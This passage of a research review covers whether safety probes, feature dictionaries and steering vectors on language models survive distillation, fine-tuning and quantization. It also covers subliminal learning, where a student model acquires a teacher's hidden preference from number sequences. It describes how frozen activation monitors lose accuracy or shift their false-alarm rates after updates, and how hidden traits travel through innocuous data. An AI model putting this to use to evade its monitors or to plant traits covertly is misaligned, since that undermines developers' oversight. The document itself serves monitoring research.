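| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

Llama's probe leads the text classifier by only 0.03, and their intervals overlap. Llama's gain after distillation, the largest among the four students, therefore started from a probe that was hardly better than counting characters. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. The probes detect sensitive subjects very well but are much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful.

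Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered the probes' AUC on the starting models by 0.09 to 0.24, whereas distillation never lowered it by more than 0.015 in the main comparisons. An auditor who checks an old probe on a distilled model using only the prompts the probe was trained on would miss the much larger drop caused by changing the prompts.

Distillation moved the scores relative to the threshold. On the students, the old probes flagged more of the alarming but benign prompts (38% to 68%). With 1,319 benign prompts, 68% means about 900 false alarms. Since the AUCs barely changed, the probes presumably also flagged more of the toxic prompts, as they would if all scores had shifted upwards.

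Choosing the threshold on XSTest didn't help. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, even on the starting models. Tsatsos attributes this to lower scores on OR-Bench. Overfitting probably contributed, because the probes were trained on the same prompts used to set the threshold. A classifier with thousands of weights and 450 training examples tends to give those examples extreme scores.

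A change to the prompt can improve such probes somewhat. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction to classify the input and read the activation at the end of the instruction. They tested the probes on datasets that weren't used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points on average, and asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean had no effect. The gain seems to come from asking the model to classify at all, and David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probes detect real harmfulness. They also didn't test distilled models, so it is unknown whether the gain persists after distillation.

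### Limits of the distillation result

All four students are models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families that underwent supervised fine-tuning on the same 800,000 samples. Tsatsos did not test on-policy distillation or any method that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities or hidden states. The fine-tuning still changed the models substantially. For a given prompt, the students' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their starting models, so the probes kept working even though the activations had changed.

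The models received the prompts as raw text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. This gave every model in a family identical tokens, but a monitor in a real product reads activations that follow those markers. A monitor on a reasoning model may also read the model's long chain of reasoning, where the students differ most from their starting models. The probes here averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt and were not applied to text the students generated.

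The labels mark which requests a well-behaved model should refuse, and Tsatsos did not record how any model responded to them. A probe could therefore keep a high AUC on a student that had become much more likely to help with harmful requests. A developer might want exactly that from a monitor of incoming requests, but a working probe is no evidence that the student is safe.

Finally, R1 itself took no part in the experiment, so the result doesn't answer the question about detectors built on the teacher.

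### Probes carried over from base to chat models

Before this work, most evidence about reusing probes came from instruction tuning, which usually starts from the same kind of base model. Tsatsos found that, in most cases, the old probes did at least as well on the chat models as on the students. Their AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027 on XSTest and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on OR-Bench.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied information that chat models refuse to give. They asked base versions of Gemma-2 and Yi for numbers such as a country's average IQ, without treating the answers as true. They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from activations on a neutral sentence naming the country. They applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the chat models' jailbroken answers.

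For many attributes, the old probes predicted the answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did much worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented personal names. Those failures may not mean that the activations had moved. The chat model may have given different answers from the base model, and probes trained on the chat model often did poorly on the same attributes too. Shrivastava and Holtzman scored the probes by correlation, which ignores any constant shift in the predictions, so, like the AUC, it can't reveal a threshold problem.

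Truthfulness probes have passed a stricter test. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B and used it to classify statements in the Instruct version. On six datasets, accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than with a direction computed on the Instruct version. Accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking, so the cut-off also still worked. For each dataset, the probe was trained on the other five, which makes it less likely that it had learned the wording of a single one.

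The same study found the opposite for refusal. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts, taken at the position and layer that best controlled refusal, had a very low cosine similarity between the base model and its instruction-tuned versions. Plausibly, models learn a stable representation of truth in pre-training but learn to refuse largely in post-training. If so, whether an old detector still works depends on when the model learned the property as well as on how much later training changed the model.

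### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features for a single model, as a crosscoder does for two. Developers have even more reason to reuse these dictionaries than to reuse probes, because training a dictionary takes far more compute. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and used it to reconstruct the chat version's activations. When they fed the reconstructions back into the chat model, it predicted text about as well as it did with a dictionary trained on the chat model itself.

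They also found that the dictionary for the first version of Gemma 2B did not work on its chat model, whose weights had changed by an unusual amount. Every dictionary was also bad at reconstructing a few extremely large activations, less than 1% of the total, which occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and at some line breaks. A probe that reads such a position could fail even when the rest of the representation has hardly changed. Tsatsos left out the start marker and averaged over eight tokens, which would reduce this risk.

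*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) separated the effect of changing the model from that of changing the text. Across six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, moving from web text to chat conversations increased the share of variance that the old dictionaries failed to explain by about 5 points, and then replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 or 3. The change of text had the larger effect, as it did with the probes.

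But features that still reconstruct activations well may respond to different inputs. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. For each of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they also listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists.

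A detector built from the base model's list would therefore use mostly the wrong features for the chat model. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since only the chat model received them in chat format. This is another reason to be careful about extending Tsatsos's result, obtained with raw prompts, to monitors that read formatted conversations.

### New probes on distilled models

Evidence about deception probes on distilled models is more limited. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six Qwen models write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a new probe on each model to recognise the deceptive arguments. The probe on DeepSeek's 7B student reached about 0.9 accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for the ordinary 7B chat model. Probes on models with fewer than 3B parameters, including DeepSeek's 1.5B student, stayed below 0.7.

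This shows that a distilled model's activations can distinguish such arguments, but not that distillation made the difference clearer. Each model wrote its own arguments, and the student's may have been easier to tell apart. The student also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the general-purpose model behind the chat version. The study doesn't test transfer because it didn't apply an existing probe to a student.

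Distillation can make harmful requests easier to detect than in a base model but still leave them harder to detect than in a chat model. In Tsatsos's data, new probes did better on the students than the original probes did on the starting models, but in three of the four families they did better still on the chat models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the XSTest AUCs were 0.899 for the starting model, 0.923 for the student and 0.951 for the chat model. *UpSafe°C* (2025) fits this pattern, since it compares DeepSeek's students with the corresponding instruction-tuned models. It reports that new probes gave less consistent results across the students' layers, and that the instruction-tuned models separated harmful from benign prompts more clearly.

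### When the old probe does lose accuracy

Tsatsos also tested four checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, one for each starting model, but left them out of the main study because they had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the starting model's, and the old probe's AUC moved by no more than 0.002. Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model was trained by reinforcement learning on a coding reward, and a frozen probe's score fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so roughly half of the loss came from keeping the old probe.

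That probe read task information from the prompt and was not a safety detector, but safety monitors can fail in the same way. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model could make its old monitors perform worse, even though retrained monitors recovered most of the lost performance.

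## How fixed thresholds and monitors fail after other model updates

Researchers have also tested old probes on models that had since been fine-tuned, quantized or replaced by a new version. They don't call these updates distillation, but the results are relevant to it because much distillation is fine-tuning on text that a teacher model wrote, and the training procedure is the same whoever wrote the text. The results conflict. In some experiments, the old probes ranked prompts much worse after the update. In others, the ranking hardly changed, but the old threshold produced up to fifteen times as many false alarms.

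### Frozen monitors after fine-tuning and quantization

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran them unchanged on updated versions of those models. One monitor detected harmful prompts, one detected personal information, and one separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts written from templates. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, which Tsatsos also trained on.

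Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and involves no further training on new text. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Duan used a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, which gives the adapter far fewer numbers to train than $W$. Duan trained adapters for general instruction following, safety and removing personal information from text, and ran each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

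Duan tested every available combination of model, monitor and update at six layers, with five random subsamples of the training data for each layer. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
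| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells, so the cause is the change in weights and not the way the adapter runs. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six trained adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be. Duan did check that an unlucky training run was not responsible, by comparing three independently trained safety adapters, whose median changes were within 0.024 of each other.

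The monitors differed as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of the XSTest cells.

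Part of this gap comes from the AUC scale, which compresses differences near 1. If we convert the medians to separations $d'$, assuming Gaussian scores, the privacy monitors lose roughly 31% of their separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors 12% each, and the XSTest monitors 8%. The privacy monitors are still clearly the most fragile, but the other three differ much less by this measure than by failure rate.

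Most of the lost information was still in the updated models. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. If an old probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.948. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal away from the direction that the old probe measures.

Duan offers two conjectures about why the privacy monitors got worse. The first is that personal information is a narrow property that may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. The second is that privacy training directly changed how the models handled such text. The second can't be the whole explanation, because the privacy monitors also lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC after safety updates in a smaller set of tests. The harmfulness monitors lost only 0.017 after privacy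 training and did worse after safety training.

Monitors that read a model's responses may degrade more than monitors that read prompts. In a check on 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. The sample is small, but the result is another reason for caution with monitors that read a student's reasoning.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models. Fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered the average AUC over six layers by 0.08 to 0.10 in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.05 to 0.08 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Doubling the number of examples did not consistently increase the drop. Quantization changed the larger model's AUC by less than 0.005 and lowered the smaller model's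 by 0.02 to 0.04, mostly at a single layer. These results support Duan's contrast between fine-tuning and quantization, but they also show that XSTest probes can be less stable than in Duan's tests.

### Thresholds that fail while AUC stays the same

Duan measured how well the old probes ranked prompts, but not how many benign prompts they flagged at a threshold chosen before the update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured that number for 16 updates between public models. Some turned a base model into a chat model, some replaced a model with its next version, and some were single steps of post-training.

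For each update, they trained a probe on 3,200 prompts with the older model and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. Because a 1% threshold depends heavily on a few high-scoring prompts, they repeated the calculation with 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and one for testing it. They used a second set of prompts for two of the updates, for a total of 18 tests.

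The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, none of the 18 monitors had gone stale. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Update | False positives: new rate ÷ old rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
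| Gemma-2-9B to its chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to its chat model | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, second step of post-training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

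In the worst case, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the random divisions.) The same update raised the share of harmless but alarming XSTest prompts flagged at one middle layer from 5% to 48%.

Wherever false positives doubled, the monitor also caught more harmful prompts, so those failures added false alarms rather than missed attacks. The downward shift in the last row is more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while false alarms almost disappeared. This is a single case, and the update also changed how the model handles token positions, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

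Measuring the overall similarity of the two models' activations would not have given a reliable warning either. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure for which 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

A looser threshold, with a target false positive rate of 5%, reduced the relative change, but false positives still at least doubled in five of the 18 tests and again fell sharply in the Mistral v0.2 case.

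### The two-moment model

A uniform shift in the scores can upset a threshold without changing the AUC, but it doesn't fully account for these results. Shire and Kim found that the spread of the scores also changed. Their two-moment model uses both the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model moves and stretches each old score $f(x)$ to match:

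$$\tilde f(x) = \mu_1 + \bigl(f(x)-\mu_0\bigr)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold $T$. Rearranging the formula shows that this is the same as leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to

$$T' = \mu_0 + (T-\mu_1)\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

Suppose benign scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.5, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.8)/1.5 = 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, and the probe flags about 15%. Either change alone would have raised the rate to about 6%.

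As with a uniform shift, the AUC stays exactly the same if harmful prompts' scores move and stretch in the same way.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for nine of the updates before they had evaluation scores for any of them. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the full model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90% of the time, and a shift without a stretch did so 73% of the time. Many of those combinations hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 that did change, the full model came that close in 17 and the shift alone in 9. Both versions use benign scores from after the update, so they can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast one from the old model alone.

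### Which updates move the scores most

The first round of fine-tuning after pre-training seems to matter most. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers release every training stage, Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning the base model on example answers multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9. The next two training steps left it within 6% of its previous value. But the first step also introduced a chat format for the prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

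Other measurements on OLMo models show the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured the probe direction for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. This direction differed by about 44° between the 7-billion-parameter base model and its later versions, and by about 34° at 32 billion parameters. The later versions differed from each other by no more than 4°. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a similar jump on OLMo-2-7B. Probe accuracy on information from the prompt rose from 79% to 95% with the first fine-tuning step and then levelled off. Most of DeepSeek's students had no earlier chat training, so their distillation resembles this first step more than the later ones.

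The subject of the training text also affects how far the false-positive rate moves from its target. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for the Mistral-7B base model on two kinds of data and measured the rate against a 1% target, averaging the error over layers. After 25 training steps, the rate was off by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety data. The Alpaca run is close to distillation on general text because an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's original answers.

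One possible reason is that safety training moves even benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The average shift along the probe's direction was slightly positive after safety training and slightly negative after Alpaca. Shire and Kim present this explanation as an interpretation. They ran each combination of data and length only once, so the exact factors could differ with another random seed.

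### Why some probes keep their ranking and others don't

Shire and Kim's results agree with those of Tsatsos, whose probes also kept their AUC on the distilled students but flagged more harmless prompts at an unchanged threshold. They conflict with the results of Duan and of Bakker and Louizos, whose probes often lost AUC as well. The set-ups differ in many ways at once.

| | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim | Duan |
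|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Distillation on 800,000 samples, or chat training | Public releases | LoRA adapters and quantization |
| Property | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Harmful prompts | Four properties, including XSTest |
| Layer | Chosen for accuracy | Chosen for accuracy | Six fixed layers |
| Tokens read | Average of the last eight | Average of the prompt | Last token |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Raw text or chat format | Chat format |
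| Regularisation | C = 1 | C = 0.001 or 0.003 | Not stated |

The property explains part of the conflict, and Duan's data provide a direct test of this. In those data, large drops were least common on XSTest, which has the kind of prompt Tsatsos used. But Bakker and Louizos saw losses of 0.05 to 0.10 on XSTest too, and Shire and Kim's harmfulness probes kept their AUC, so something else must also contribute.

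Larger updates are unlikely to be more damaging simply because of their size. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples reduced AUC less than training on a few hundred refusals did. Shire and Kim varied the length of training and found that, for every dataset they tried, the threshold was furthest off after the shortest run, 25 steps. The activations had also shifted furthest at that point. Early training may disturb activations and longer training may partly undo this, but that is conjecture.

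A more promising explanation is that narrow training on refusals or safety disturbs exactly what a harmfulness probe measures. This would explain why Duan's harmfulness monitors did worse after safety training than after privacy training, and why safety data moved Shire and Kim's thresholds far more than Alpaca did. It also fits Bakker and Louizos, who trained only on refusals. DeepSeek's samples, by contrast, were mostly reasoning problems. Safety content alone can't be the cause, because developers also include it when they train chat models, and old probes kept their AUC on those. No experiment has tested whether narrowness matters by mixing the same refusals into a broader dataset and comparing the results.

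Layer choice seems to explain little. Duan's fixed layers include some that a developer might never choose, but Duan found damage at most depths. When Shire and Kim looked beyond their chosen layers, they found one AUC drop of 0.106, but the largest drop was below 0.05 in eight of ten series of layers.

Some evidence suggests that reading a single token makes a probe more fragile. With scores averaged over the user's message, the first fine-tuning step of OLMo-2 raised AUC by 0.003. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the formatted prompt, AUC fell by 0.048, close to what Duan counts as a large drop. They also reselected the layer and regularisation for that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading one token. The effect may arise because the model prepares its reply at the last token, and fine-tuning mainly changes replies. Averaging would also dilute any disturbance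 limited to one position.

The chat format by itself doesn't make old probes lose AUC. Shire and Kim used it for both models in eight of their tests, and AUC changed by less than 0.005 in all eight. Changing the format during an update could still cause failures, because the old threshold would then apply to inputs in a form the old model never processed. Duan kept the format the same throughout, so a format change can't explain the failures in that study.

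Regularisation penalises large probe weights, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. A weakly regularised probe can rely on small, incidental differences in its training prompts, which an update may easily disturb. When Shire and Kim weakened the regularisation to C = 1, their largest AUC drop at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos also used C = 1, with far fewer training prompts, and the probes still ranked prompts well on the students.

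Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs had a median AUC change of about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's. They describe this gap as unexplained, and they changed the model, data and task at the same time. The run closest to a large drop was again a short one on safety data. Its AUC fell by 0.047 after 25 steps on HH-harmless, a set of conversations about harmful requests. This is weak evidence because some of the training conversations contained prompts from the evaluation set.

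A direct test would run Duan's four monitors on DeepSeek's students, using both the last token and an average over the prompt, but none of these studies did so. Until someone does, the good AUCs on distilled models are evidence only about harmful-request probes that average over several tokens. A developer whose privacy monitor reads the last token has more reason to doubt that it will still work.

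## Steering vectors in distilled models

A steering test is needed to check whether a direction still controls a model's behaviour, because a probe can score well even when the direction does not. In one test, steering strongly changed a chat model's answers but had almost no effect on a distilled model of the same architecture. Other experiments show that a student can learn a steering vector from its teacher's text alone, as long as both began as the same model.

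### Why steering is a stricter test than reading

In symbols, steering changes each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is a direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. If $\hat d$ comes from a linear probe, a positive $\alpha$ raises that probe's score on every token, whether or not the later layers respond. Researchers therefore can't use the score to tell whether steering worked and have to look at what the model writes.

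Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but the later layers use only the first to decide whether to refuse. A probe on the second coordinate has an AUC of 1, but changing that coordinate never changes whether the model refuses.

Researchers usually plot a dose-response curve, which shows how often the behaviour occurs at several steering strengths $\alpha$. If the direction controls the behaviour, the rate should rise steadily as $\alpha$ moves one way and fall as it moves the other. A change at one strength is weaker evidence, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. *CogBias* (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models away from cognitive biases and found that any sufficiently large push lowered the bias scores. The learned directions did slightly better than perpendicular ones overall, but none of eight separate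 comparisons showed a significant difference.

A steering direction can also outperform random controls. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested bias directions in five families of chat models. Subtracting these directions corrected 7% to 20% of the answers that a biasing cue had flipped, compared with under 5% for random directions of the same size.

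Even in a model that hasn't been distilled, a probe can detect something that steering fails to change. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering with fixed directions improved the answers, although the same code did change refusals. The probe was weak, but Liu also found a likely reason for the failure. About 88% of the direction overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12 points.

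### A bias direction in two descendants of Llama

Liu and Sreedhar ran the most direct test on a distilled model in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. They wrote 470 items covering 11 categories of cognitive bias, such as ignoring base rates or judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Without steering, the lure rate (how often a model gives the tempting, biased answer) was 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model was still highly vulnerable to some kinds of item.

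The steering vector was the direction of a linear probe on activations from just before the model starts its answer, and it was added throughout generation. On the three most vulnerable categories, Llama's lure rate fell monotonically from 69% at $\alpha = -5$ to 31% at $\alpha = +5$, a drop of 37.5 points, and no answers were incoherent. Steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise the rate with one sign and lower it with the other.

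In R1-Distill, the same kind of steering produced only small changes, in no consistent order, at each of four layers. At layer 31, the lure rate varied by 5 points over the full range of steering strengths. A linear probe could still read the bias distinction from the model's activations.

Liu and Sreedhar steered Llama with its own direction, but they don't make clear whether they steered R1-Distill with Llama's direction or its own. They write that Llama's direction "does not transfer cleanly", which suggests that they reused it for R1-Distill. However, they also steered at R1-Distill's own "probe peak", which suggests that they fitted a probe to that model. If they used R1-Distill's own direction, the result is a clear case of a direction that can be used to read a property but not to control it. If they used Llama's, the direction might simply have rotated. But a rotation like the one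 Tsatsos measured for Llama's safety direction would not be enough to explain the result. After a 35° turn, 82% of the push still goes along the new direction, which should leave most of a 37.5-point effect if the response is roughly linear.

The steering may also have been too weak. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with a unit vector at a strength of −100, chosen on held-out data. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so this doesn't prove that a strength of 5 was too low for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But in one of Liu and Sreedhar's follow-up checks, steering barely changed the model's output probabilities on the prompt, so we can learn little about the direction from steering's failure to change the answers.

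Another possible cause is the long reasoning that R1-Distill writes before it answers. A direction fitted to activations from before the first word may no longer match the activations hundreds of tokens later. Liu and Sreedhar's diagnostics support this explanation, since a linear probe's ability to separate the classes changes as a model reasons.

Distilled models respond to some steering. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used vectors taken from the activations of DeepSeek's distilled models to make those same models backtrack more often. Liu and Sreedhar accordingly limit their claim to a fixed direction at a fixed scale. They don't rule out steering with calibrated strengths, at several layers at once, or with nonlinear methods.

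The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The chat model is neither the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B nor its starting model, which was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference could come from Meta's chat training making the direction effective in the chat model, rather than from distillation making it ineffective in R1-Distill. Running the same test on the base model would help tell these explanations apart.

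### How a student acquires its teacher's vector

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to cats, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named cats as its favourite animal 68% of the time, up from 2%.

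They explain this with two vectors. The teacher's vector is the average change that the cat prompt causes in the starting model's activations. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning causes, with a neutral prompt both times:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{start}}(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_{\text{start}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{start}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

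The cosine between the teacher's and student's vectors rose steadily during training. In a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, it stayed at about 0.1. Vectors for different traits might resemble each other just because they all come from number sequences, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part common to all traits. After that, teacher and student vectors for the same trait still had a high cosine, while the cosine for different traits was typically near zero.

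Further experiments tested whether the vectors caused the behaviour. Adding the student's vector to the starting model made it name cats much more often. Setting the student's activation along that vector to the starting model's value removed over half of the acquired preference. Removing the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Steering an unprompted teacher with the vector produced numbers that passed on the preference. The layers and strengths differed between these tests, so the results show only that a single vector can account for most of the effect under favourable settings.

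Numbers can transmit a preference for cats because the vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so learning the vector helps it predict those numbers. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding the teacher's vector to the starting model and measuring how well it predicted the teacher's sequences. Adding the vector closed about 32% of the gap in prediction between having no cat prompt and having one.

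To test the idea more generally, they replaced the prompt with known steering vectors, some meaningful and some random. They compared the changes that steering and fine-tuning made to the activations at layer 22:

$$\cos\big(h_{\text{steered}} - h_{\text{start}},\; h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The baselines were teachers steered with a random vector or with another trait's vector. Every student learned its own teacher's vector, even when that vector was random. But the students' behaviour shifted only when the vector was strong enough to change the teacher's behaviour.

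### When the vector or the trait fails to transfer

The shared starting model is essential. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of several sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's cat numbers.

| Student | Names cats before training | Names cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
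| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Transfer between Qwen and OLMo models also failed in both directions. This agrees with the theoretical result that a student's coordinates come from its own starting weights, so a vector from another model has no fixed meaning in the student. This kind of transfer is therefore unlikely when developers distil a large model into a small one, which is the usual use of distillation. R1 and its Llama and Qwen students don't share a starting model either. The risk is greater when developers distil specialised copies of a model back into the original.

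Some traits don't transfer even between identical models. For four of the 16 animals, the steering vectors never made the starting model name the animal, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four.

The training method matters too, but researchers disagree about how much. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning instead of a small adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%. An audit that used a different system prompt could therefore miss the trait. However, *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) got transfer with full fine-tuning by steering the teacher with a trained vector instead of a prompt. The students' activations shifted along this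 vector, most strongly around the layers where it was applied in the teacher, and generally shifted the opposite way when the vector was subtracted in the teacher.

Students of prompted teachers may learn something other than a single vector. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students of steered Gemma and Llama models imitated the teacher's vector, but students of prompted ones didn't, even though the prompted Llama teachers passed on their preferences almost completely. Part of the conflict with Blank and colleagues may come from the reference vector, which Hadley and Gultepe derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the change caused by the system prompt. But the choice of reference vector can't explain why training a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed to reproduce the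 preference reliably.

A single vector also doesn't explain some of what students learn. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired capabilities as well as preferences. On counts larger than any in the teacher's training data, one student was right 11.1% of the time, while a model steered with an optimised vector was right 0.0% of the time. The single-vector account is therefore best supported for steered teachers and simple preferences.

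### Learning from text or from probabilities

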